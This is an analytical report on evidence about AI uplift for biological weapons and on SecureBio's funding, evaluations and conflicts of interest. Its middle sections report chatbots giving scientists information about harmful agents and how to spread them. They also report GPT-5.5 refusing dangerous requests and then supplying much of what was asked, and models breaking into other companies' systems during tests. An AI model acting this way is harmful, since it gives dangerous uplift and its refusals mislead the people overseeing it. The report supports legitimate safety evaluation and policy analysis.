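In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests practical knowledge with questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, and experts also reviewed the questions. Many include original photographs or microscope images, so a model has to interpret what a scientist would see. The test covers methods useful for both good and harmful research, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

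Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field. If o3 answered all 322 questions, chance would account for only about five points either way, too little to explain its lead over the experts.

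The experts' low average shows how hard the questions were, but o3 got more than half of them wrong. In their own laboratories, the experts could have asked a colleague or repeated the experiment.

Newer models still do well on the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the highest scorers on the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. By the report's count, these are 107 of the test's 279 questions. Beam's developers warn against treating the results as performance on the whole test, so the results are not directly comparable with o3's score.

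AI companies helped to pay for the test, which is one of the best-known pieces of evidence that their products could be dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supported the test through the AI Safety Fund.

### From answering questions to doing the work

A high score shows that a model can give good advice in response to precise questions, which virologists wrote for the test. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, may describe the problem badly, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Even with perfect instructions, a person needs steady hands, clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which people mostly learn by practice.

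Beginners get a lot of help from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Those with access often matched or beat experts, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The 2023 studies lacked this comparison, which answers the objection about search engines fairly convincingly for written problems, but the study could not show whether AI helps as much with physical laboratory work.

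### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI.

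The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but they had to find out how to do each task and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Together the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

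The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Hong and colleagues registered this measure before the trial began, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, so the trial avoids most of the weaknesses of the MIT studies.

The result is still very uncertain, as AI may have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of 1,000 similar beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the interval is compatible with between 16 and 172 succeeding with AI.

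The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected a large gap, with rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

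Other results lean toward a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group grew cells properly, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded roughly six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a small benefit still seems more likely than none.

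Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that they were missing something. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. In the DNA task, AI users asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

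Newer models probably make fewer of those mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, GPT-5 became available partway through, and several generations have been released since. If someone repeated the trial now, the result would most likely change on the DNA task. Better text should help less with skills that people learn by watching, unless the AI can watch them through a camera and correct them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and there is no known trial of similar size with 2026 models.

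A real attacker would also face different conditions. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they barred participants from studying at home and ended the trial after eight weeks, while an attacker could take years. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer.

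### The 2026 transcripts

Esvelt kept questioning chatbots himself. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that he and other scientists shared with the newspaper that spring. His were with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In general terms, the chatbots gave him information about harmful agents, the damage they could do and ways to spread them. He considered some of the conversations too dangerous to share.

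He had given a more theatrical warning in 2023. He used ChatGPT to find out which raw materials to buy for a dangerous pathogen, then packed them, unassembled, in a box of test tubes. A colleague took the box to a meeting at the White House.

The companies replied that such text does not give anyone a real ability to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act. OpenAI said something similar about one of Esvelt's examples. Google said its biologists had found the information public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests scientists had shown the newspaper.

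The companies are right that a transcript doesn't measure ability, and the laboratory trial supports their point for beginners. Esvelt is an expert who knows what to ask, and he chose which conversations to share, so the examples don't show how often a chatbot gives such answers or whether an ordinary person could use them.

But the outside experts who read the transcripts were mostly thinking about skilled people. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, told the Times that some of the logistical advice could help trained biologists refine a plan. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Both men had helped oversee the laboratory trial, Kuhn on its advisory board and Hanke on a committee that checked attendance. Their comments don't contradict the trial, because a tool that does little for beginners may do more for someone who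 already has the skills.

In at least one case outside the laboratory, police in India arrested a physician whom they accused of planning an attack with a toxin. A lead investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information was already available online. The case suggests that would-be attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots made the physician more dangerous.

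The transcripts are most useful for finding gaps in safeguards. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, says the companies can't fix problems that no expert has warned them about. He wants them to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. Sceptics answer that limiting what AI can do in biology could slow the development of new drugs.

### Did worried donors pay for the evidence?

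1a3orn's main charge was that Open Philanthropy had paid for almost all the bad papers in the review. 1a3orn wrote that it should stop funding research that would give the same result "no matter the state of the world". Readers can partly check the funding claim against the main studies' funding statements.

| Study | Main result | Group with internet only? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbots gave students worrying information | No | No funder named; Open Philanthropy supported the course |
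| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Retrained model helped, but nobody learned everything | No | Open Philanthropy |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Best model beat most experts on written questions | Experts could use the internet | AI Safety Fund |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | No significant difference for beginners | Yes | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |

The charge fits the 2023 studies fairly well. A donor worried about this risk paid for one of them and for the course that produced the other. Neither had a control group, and in both cases the researchers based recommendations for governments and AI companies on weak evidence. Policy writers then cited the classroom exercise as support, giving it far more influence than an hour of questions could justify.

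It fits the donor's wider record less well. Commenters on 1a3orn's post pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle was based. One of them linked to other research funded by Open Philanthropy, which argues that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. Esvelt himself reported in 2025 that trained biologists did no better with a chatbot than with web search at predicting the dangers of a hypothetical organism, though he tested very few people.

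The laboratory trial is the best evidence against the charge. Sentinel Bio is a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, so it had good reason to expect an alarming result, but the result was mostly reassuring. It is unclear who funds Sentinel Bio. The Frontier Model Forum's members sell the models that the trial tested, so they have an interest in reassuring results. Sentinel Bio and the forum each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no funder had authority over the trial's design.

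Lennart Justen, a co-author of the open-weight study, and Jasper Götting, the first author of the Virology Capabilities Test, also helped run the trial by serving on its attendance committee with Hanke. Their willingness to help with a preregistered trial that could easily produce reassuring results suggests that this circle of researchers did not only want frightening ones.

In these few studies, the method explains the results better than the funder does. The alarming findings come from conversations and written tests, while the only reassuring one is from a laboratory. Donors probably mainly influence which questions researchers ask. One commenter who favours open models wanted to know whether AI helps people make weapons more than it helps with other work. None of these studies measured that, and a donor who worries mainly about misuse has little reason to fund the comparison.

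Some of the evidence is secret, which makes the dispute harder to settle. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the job, agreed in the same discussion that the early papers did not show any added risk from existing models. But the employee said that specialists had also based their views on examples too dangerous to publish. The employee conceded that someone who had misread such an example would still be wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that uses secret evidence to argue for new laws should pay trusted opponents to examine its case. Neither SecureBio nor Open Philanthropy is known to have done so.

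## SecureBio: a nonprofit from an MIT laboratory and its changing donors

In 2021, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory began the Nucleic Acid Observatory, the project to find new viruses in sewage. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, now runs it and tests AI models for biological risk. A cryptocurrency fund that had promised SecureBio $1.2 million collapsed in 2022, and Open Philanthropy became SecureBio's largest known donor. In August 2026, SecureBio announced $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of a company whose models SecureBio evaluates.

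### Why a project leaves a university

SecureBio does not appear to have publicly explained why the project left MIT, but its finances suggest that hiring was one of the attractions. In 2023 SecureBio had eight employees and spent $621,430 on their wages, according to Intellispect, a database of nonprofit tax filings. It paid another $797,000 to four software contractors, one of whom received $288,000. A university laboratory relies mostly on students and postdoctoral researchers, who need publications and leave after a few years. DNA companies are unlikely to trust their daily orders to software that depends on such a team.

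A nonprofit can also change direction quickly. SecureBio spent much of 2023 studying the safety of far-UVC, a germicidal light. It held expert workshops, released a major paper and designed a clinical study, then ended the project because it could not afford to run the study. A professor could make the same decision, but it might disrupt the work of a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on the subject.

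Leaving MIT slightly reduces the researchers' direct funding, but they no longer have to persuade the university to cover a much larger gap in overhead. If MIT had received the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the observatory in 2025, with overhead capped at 10% of direct costs, about $3.12 million would have paid for the work itself. MIT would have received about $970,000 less in overhead than at the 41% average for its federal research. A nonprofit may charge 15%, which leaves $2.98 million for direct costs, about $136,000 less than at MIT.

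Leaving MIT also makes policy work and confidential work easier. Open Philanthropy funds SecureBio to develop policy proposals as well as technology, and SecureBio can take public positions without involving a university. It also keeps some of its AI tests private and withholds dangerous findings, which would be awkward at a university that values open publication.

As an independent nonprofit, SecureBio pays for legal and accounting services that MIT provides to its laboratories out of overhead. It spent about $152,000 on them in 2023. It reported no spending on premises that year, so it was probably still using someone else's space.

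### From the laboratory to a separate organisation

SecureBio spent $186,279 in 2022, the first year for which it filed accounts. Its spending rose to $2.85 million in 2023 and $4.25 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Securebio Inc*. In 2023 the observatory's staff collected wastewater from a large American airport and one of the country's biggest treatment plants. They also built virus-like particles to test how well wastewater monitoring works.

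SecureBio's other large project that year was the SecureDNA screening software. SecureBio released an early version to testers and prepared a public trial version. SecureDNA is now legally separate from SecureBio, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio*. The $1.5 million for SecureDNA in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round should therefore not count as SecureBio's income. That award is larger than the $890,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIT and three other universities for the original research.

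Esvelt was an unpaid director of SecureBio who reported half an hour of work a week. Michael Specter, who had taught with him at MIT, first appears as a director in the 2024 filing. Esvelt may have left the board that year, though no announcement is known. The filing still names him, but it has to include anyone who served as a director at any time during the year.

### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed a $1.2 million grant for SecureBio to hire staff, more than six times what SecureBio spent that year. By June, four months after its launch, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

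On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that it would probably not honour its commitments. This badly hurt some recipients. Korbinian Kettnaker, for example, had just started a PhD at Cambridge on the promise of $158,000, none of which had arrived. He could not find other funding and left in February.

The bankruptcy estate could ask recipients who had already been paid to return the money. Reuters explained that payments made in the 90 days before the filing, from about 13 August, were open to such a claim. The estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. BERI, which had spent Open Philanthropy's money on behalf of Esvelt's laboratory, returned everything it had received from FTX.

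How much of the $1.2 million reached SecureBio is not public, and neither is whether SecureBio returned any. Its accounts narrow the possibilities somewhat. SecureBio took in $3,249,854 more than it spent in 2022 and $1,465,335 more in 2023. Together these come to

$3,249,854 + $1,465,335 = $4,715,189,

which is exactly the net assets that SecureBio reported at the end of 2023. It therefore made no separate adjustment for returned grants. It also reported debts of only $140,051, so it had not set aside a large sum for the FTX estate.

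The simplest explanation is that SecureBio received little or none of the money directly. It could also have received a payment and kept it, or subtracted a repayment from its reported income. It could have repaid money after 2023 too, but a large repayment seems less likely because SecureBio had recorded no such debt. A bankruptcy lawyer told Reuters that FTX had two years to make claims, and that period ended in November 2024.

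Open Philanthropy may have filled the gap. It had paused most of its funding for long-term risks after FTX collapsed, but promised to keep considering urgent requests. It also invited applications from FTX grantees who were still waiting for money or wanted to set money aside to return it. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, and noted that its grants to affected organisations appear elsewhere in its database.

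Open Philanthropy made its first known award to SecureBio, $1,420,937 over three years, in the month FTX collapsed. It described the award as support for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology and did not mention FTX. Its investigations typically take one to three months, so this one had probably started before anyone knew that FTX would fail. The award was still large enough to replace the whole $1.2 million, though over a longer period.

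SecureBio ended 2022 with assets of $3.26 million, more than it spent in 2023. The collapse may have delayed some hiring, but there is no sign that it threatened the organisation.

### Open Philanthropy's awards

Open Philanthropy made four more awards to SecureBio over the next two and a half years.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 | 3 years | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology |
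| August 2023 | $570,000 | — | Early-warning project led by Jeff Kaufman |
| November 2024 | $4,000,000 | 3 years | General support |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | — | Nucleic Acid Observatory |
| March 2025 | $37,000 | — | Experts' performance on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| **Total** | **$9,457,937** | | |

Open Philanthropy first recommended $340,000 for the 2023 award, then raised the figure in the same entry to $570,000 in October 2024, which is why the award appears at two different amounts. The funder gave no reason for the extra $230,000, which may have kept the project going until the larger awards arrived.

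The total is nearly twice the $4.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave Esvelt's group directly at MIT, and it came in less than half the time. The terms also became looser. SecureBio can spend the $4 million from Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* on anything within its overall mission, so it can move the money between sewage monitoring and AI. The next award, described in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*, was again for a particular programme, with $3.43 million for more sequencing and for research on early-warning systems.

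The smallest award, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, supported a study of how a group of experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI companies had also helped to fund the test. It is unclear whether the study produced the expert scores that SecureBio published or came later, which makes it harder to establish who paid for this evidence about AI and biological weapons.

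SecureBio received $4.25 million in contributions in 2023, none of it from government grants. Open Philanthropy's original $340,000 and a third of its 2022 award would make up only 19% of that, so other donors gave a great deal. The filing does not list them, and some may have been acting on Open Philanthropy's advice.

The AI division has since found government customers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission had chosen it, as part of a group led by FAR.AI, to develop tests of biological threats from AI. SecureBio already had a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The division tripled its staff in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

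### What the OpenAI Foundation is paying for

The $17.2 million grant is larger than SecureBio's total revenue from 2022 to 2024, which was $15.1 million. In its announcement, SecureBio promised that within a year it would get usable results three days after collecting a sample instead of 14, sequence an average of 80 billion read pairs a week, and collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

Speed matters because an outbreak grows while the laboratory works. If infections double every T days, an alarm that comes 11 days sooner catches the outbreak when it is smaller by a factor of

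2^(11/T).

The factor is about 3 if the doubling time is seven days and nearly 13 if it is three days. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, more automation and faster data processing rather than new science, which makes the target more believable.

The increase in sequencing depends mainly on money. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but runs well below that because the sequencing machines' disposable parts are expensive. Eighty billion read pairs across 80 samples would be a billion per sample. SecureBio also plans to check whether its methods miss any class of virus and to pay outside consultants to look for ways around the system.

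SecureBio argues for urgency partly by analogy with computer security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. SecureBio says that models' scores in cybersecurity and biology rise together, so similar real-world abilities in biology could follow quickly. The scores may well rise together, but an AI agent can carry out a computer attack by itself, while making a virus takes physical work. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners in the physical work. Early detection would be valuable even if the analogy fails, since natural pandemics also spread before anyone notices them.

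The grant fits the Foundation's wider plans. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand the risks of AI. He gave priority to biological defences that work against any pathogen. If the SecureBio grant is part of that sum, it is up to 13% of it. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and that the grant should help other funders judge what a full system would cost.

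### Safeguards against a conflict of interest

The OpenAI Foundation has almost the same board as the OpenAI company, and its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company. A SecureBio report that damaged the company could therefore shrink the endowment of the Foundation, SecureBio's largest known donor.

SecureBio may spend the grant only on detection. The AI division has its own leadership, budget and planned work, and the grant does not restrict what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. According to SecureBio, its general rules for assessing models also forbid payments that depend on the results. AI companies see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

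These rules should prevent the cruder kinds of interference, but they are weaker against the effects of money on an organisation with two divisions and one board. If the Foundation pays for detection, SecureBio can use more of its general support for AI work, so the grant may indirectly help the division that evaluates OpenAI. The grant is also about four times SecureBio's total spending in 2024. Once the detection division has hired people and expanded to new cities, everyone in the AI division will know that their colleagues' jobs may depend on a renewal.

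The AI division also has a more direct financial link with the companies it assesses. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of their evaluations and does other evaluations for free. OpenAI paid for the evaluation of GPT-5.5, and no separate division stood between the evaluators and the money. The amounts are not public and are probably far below $17.2 million, but this arrangement predates the grant and would continue without it.

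SecureBio's policy is to disclose in every public report whether a company paid. Its post on GPT-5.5 gives the dates of access and the model settings but does not appear to disclose OpenAI's payment. The policy cites a later model as the most recent example, so SecureBio may have written the rule after publishing the post, but it should still have told readers about the payment.

### The GPT-5.5 assessment

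The best evidence of SecureBio's independence comes from April 2026. OpenAI gave it access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. By then the Foundation and SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months. The grant looked likely, but the Foundation had not decided, so SecureBio had a strong reason not to annoy anyone at OpenAI.

SecureBio found that the newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken it. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions.

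In the most damaging finding, the model sometimes declined a dangerous request, offered a supposedly safer alternative, and then gave information that met much of the original request. On one planning task, it began every attempt with a refusal but still earned points for its answer, so counting refusals would have overstated its safety.

SecureBio also described the model's refusals in conversation as "relatively robust" and found that it regularly steered users toward less hazardous answers. But SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off its separate content filter for the tests. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

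SecureBio published this criticism while the grant was pending, which is strong evidence that it was not suppressing bad news. The report might still have been more critical if there had been no prospect of a grant. Despite the criticism, the Foundation approved the money, and OpenAI included a section on SecureBio's evaluation in its safety documentation for the model.

SecureBio has continued to test OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a version of the model without learned refusals, which shows what a user might get after defeating the safeguards. By October 2026 SecureBio had published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite that assessment as evidence that models can outperform experts at solving laboratory problems.

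### The risk of gradual leniency

One of the SecureBio employees who worked on the grant has publicly expressed the worry that evaluators will slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to. The employee considers this a greater danger than OpenAI asking for a favourable report, which the employee does not expect. The employee has promised to object publicly, and to resign if necessary, if anyone uses detection funding to put pressure on the AI division. The employee sees the same problem with donations from Anthropic staff, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too, and also worries that evaluators might become unfairly harsh to prove their independence.

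Leniency would be hard to spot in the test scores, which follow from fixed questions and marking rules. It would more likely affect which tests SecureBio chooses to run, how hard its experts try to get around a refusal, and whether a summary calls a safeguard "robust" or "inconsistent". Outsiders could look for it by asking readers who don't know which company made a model to rate how severe each report's conclusions are, given its results. The estimated effect of the grant would be

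(OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose the average severity of reports on OpenAI falls from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale, while the average for other companies falls from 7 to 6.5. The estimate is then −0.5. With only a few reports a year, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so detecting the kind of drift the employee fears would take years. A quicker check is to compare SecureBio's conclusions with those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also evaluated GPT-5.5.

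SecureBio's government contracts give it a reason to evaluate AI companies strictly, because regulators have little use for a lenient evaluator. This incentive is weaker if regulators cannot detect leniency.

The grant might also lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards because detection has improved, or to point to the Foundation's generosity when critics demand something more costly. The SecureBio employee considers this political cover the grant's most serious drawback, but expects the benefits to outweigh it. Companies have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards, and an earlier alarm would prevent only part of the harm from an attack. The employee also points out that the argument for refusing to build defences in order to keep companies frightened would imply that making the world visibly more dangerous could be a good idea.

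That answer is a convincing reason to accept the money. It does less to address the pressure on OpenAI, which depends on whether politicians and the public treat the grant as a substitute for safer models.

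## How dependent the groups became on a few donors

Of the groups Open Philanthropy funded, SecureBio and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) probably depended on it most, and Aleksander Madry's laboratory least. FutureTech received more money from Open Philanthropy than any of these three, but how much of its budget that covered is not public. A group depends on a funder to the extent that its work would shrink or change if that funder left and no other replaced it, so grant size alone is a poor measure of dependence.

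### Six groups and four tests

For each group, the table shows the main donor's share of known funding, what happened when support ended or changed, who else might fund the same work, and what conditions came with the money.

| Group | Main donor's share | When support ended or changed | Other funders | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech | Unknown; $20.3 million from Open Philanthropy | Largest award ended around March 2026; no visible cuts while later money lasts | Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support some researchers | Broad topic |
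| Madry's laboratory | Unknown, probably small | Madry left for OpenAI before the award ended | Government science agencies, AI companies | One topic |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group | Unknown; FLI paid for one student | FLI paused its fellowships after he had finished | Schmidt Sciences, possibly the British government | Narrow definition of eligible research; later a pledge about jobs |
| MAIA | About 50% to 75% of its parent's grants | Open Philanthropy closed its university programme, but MAIA still names it as its funder | Few known | Running costs and office space |
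| Sculpting Evolution | Unknown; $4.9 million directly from Open Philanthropy | Last large award ended around December 2025; only a $264,000 gift is known since | Federal agencies, Musk Foundation | Narrowed to biosecurity, then loosened |
| SecureBio | 72% until August 2026, then 31% | FTX's fund collapsed; Open Philanthropy became the largest known donor | OpenAI Foundation, governments | Some money for any purpose, some only for detection |

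Only two of the groups have enough public figures for a useful estimate of the donor's share of their funding. MAIA's parent, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, recorded $3.5 million in grants in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's known awards to the parent total $2.6 million, or 74% of that amount. But the parent became tax-exempt only in November 2023, according to a public profile, so some of the earliest money may have gone through another organisation. The two awards made after that date total 51% of the recorded grants.

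None of these groups offers a clear case of a donor withdrawing its support. The collapse of the FTX fund comes closest, but it does not seem to have threatened SecureBio. FutureTech probably still has money from its later awards, and Madry left his laboratory before its grant ended. The groups have therefore survived changes in funding, but there is little evidence on whether they could survive without a funder like Open Philanthropy.

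How much a group depends on a donor is often determined less by the donor's share of the budget than by whether others would replace the money. A donor that supplies 70% of a budget leaves a gap of 7% if others would replace nine-tenths of its funding, while one that supplies 30% leaves a gap of 30% if nobody else would fund the work. Robustness research is close to the first case, since a US government agency was already paying for it before Madry's award. A student group devoted to the risk of human extinction is probably closer to the second.

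DNA synthesis screening has already attracted another large donor. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported SecureDNA with $803,000 in the second half of 2023, $128,000 in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025. The total of $2.4 million is almost three times what Open Philanthropy gave MIT and three other universities for the original research. But Tallinn shares Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risk, so his support is not evidence that a government or an ordinary science foundation would have paid for the work.

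Strict conditions on a grant can reduce a group's independence or protect it. FLI's definition of eligible research limits what a student can propose. The OpenAI Foundation restricts its SecureBio grant to detection, which keeps the money away from the staff who evaluate OpenAI's models. MAIA's grants pay for general running costs, so its organisers are free to decide what to do, but the whole operation is vulnerable if the grants stop.

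### How concentrated is SecureBio's funding?

Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The same calculation works for donors:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one donor's share of the total, written as a fraction. A group with a single donor scores 1, and a group with four equal donors scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

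The shares for SecureBio are based on Open Philanthropy's five awards, the OpenAI Foundation's grant, the tax filings summarised by Grantable, and three announcements of Tallinn's giving. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $548,000 for SecureBio, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists another $254,000, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $754,000.

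Tallinn's award of $548,000 probably appears twice in the public record. The tax filings show a 2023 grant of exactly that amount from Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on money from other donors, so the table counts the sum once. The table leaves out Tallinn's money for SecureDNA, some of which passed through SecureBio, and the $1.2 million that FTX's fund promised.

| Donor | Known grants | Share before August 2026 | Share afterwards |
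|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $17,200,000 | — | 56.7% |
| Open Philanthropy | $9,457,937 | 72.1% | 31.2% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,556,000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Aphorism Foundation | $1,160,000 | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Founders Pledge, 2024 | $342,159 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Waking Up Foundation | $270,000 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Four smaller sources | $326,922 | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Before the OpenAI Foundation's grant,

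H = 0.721² + 0.119² + 0.088² + … ≈ 0.54

and afterwards,

H = 0.567² + 0.312² + 0.051² + 0.038² + … ≈ 0.42.

SecureBio's funding thus became somewhat less concentrated, going from the equivalent of 1.8 equal donors to 2.4, but one donor still accounts for more than half of it. The table covers only grants. A directory of federal contractors also lists one US government award to SecureBio, worth $331,800. Including it would lower the two figures to 0.52 and 0.41.

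These results are less certain than they look, because the sources of much of SecureBio's income have not been publicly disclosed. Its revenue from 2022 to 2024 was $15.1 million, but the known grants from those years total $8.9 million. If the other $6.2 million came from many small donors, the OpenAI Foundation's grant would have raised H from about 0.25 to 0.29, making the funding more concentrated. If it all came from Open Philanthropy through accounts that hid its name, the grant would have lowered H from 0.67 to 0.41.

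The second case is probably nearer the truth. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, which describes its sewage monitoring in late 2025, says that the organisation's work is "primarily funded by Coefficient Giving". A fall in concentration is therefore more likely than a rise, but the size of the fall is a guess.

The index also adds up money from different years. The OpenAI Foundation's grant supports a plan for the next year, while Open Philanthropy's $4 million for general support covers three years. If SecureBio had only the new grant, a third of that $4 million and another $754,000 from Tallinn to spend in a year, H for that year would be about 0.80. The cumulative figure could therefore make SecureBio's funding look secure just as it was hiring people whose salaries depended on the renewal of one grant.

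The index also does not show which part of an organisation depends on which donor. SecureBio's AI division cannot spend the OpenAI Foundation's money, so its funding is no more diverse than before. Some groups outside SecureBio also depend on its donors. SecureBio sequences sewage with a coalition of laboratories that covered twenty cities by October 2025. It uses a Coefficient Giving grant to pay for sequencing at a University of Missouri facility, so a cut to SecureBio's funding could stop that work. Other coalition members have money from the research organisation Inkfish, their own universities or the National Science Foundation, which would help the network survive.

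The index treats donors as independent even when they have much in common. For example, Jacob Trefethen, whom the OpenAI Foundation chose to help direct its spending, came from Coefficient Giving (Almeida 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety*). People who have worked together may well like the same projects and lose interest in them at the same time.

SecureBio's two largest donors both have money tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake in OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic to his charity in 2025. That stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. A fall in the value of AI companies could leave both donors with less to give. SecureBio also evaluates models from both companies, so the new grant added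 a second donor with a possible conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's interest is more direct because its board overlaps with OpenAI's.

### Choosing researchers, topics and conclusions

A donor can influence research by choosing which researchers to fund, shaping what they study, or altering what they conclude. The evidence from MIT that donors had such influence is strong for the choice of researchers, moderate for the choice of topics, and weak for the conclusions.

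Donors decided which groups could grow. Neil Thompson used Open Philanthropy's 2022 award to launch FutureTech, and more than half of the robustness money went to Madry and three researchers from his circle. Personal ties sometimes concentrated that choice further. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to the MIT group of Max Tegmark, his co-founder at FLI. The evaluators in that year's funding round had recommended $223,000, but Tallinn made the award on his own before the round ended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

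The fund's normal process involves more people in the decision. Evaluators estimate how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant, Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software combines their answers into a list of grants. The system tends to favour a project that one person is enthusiastic about over one that everybody finds acceptable. In 2025 a dozen evaluators took part in three tracks, and those in a single track recommended all of SecureBio's $754,000. One donor's money can therefore reflect several people's judgement, which the Herfindahl index does not measure.

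The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. In 2025 it introduced pledges that match donations from others, and it gave higher scores to applicants who took part of their award in that form. The fund said one aim was to increase the "fundraising robustness and independence" of the organisations it supports. Neither SecureBio's award nor SecureDNA's included a matching pledge, so neither group had to find other donors to collect its money.

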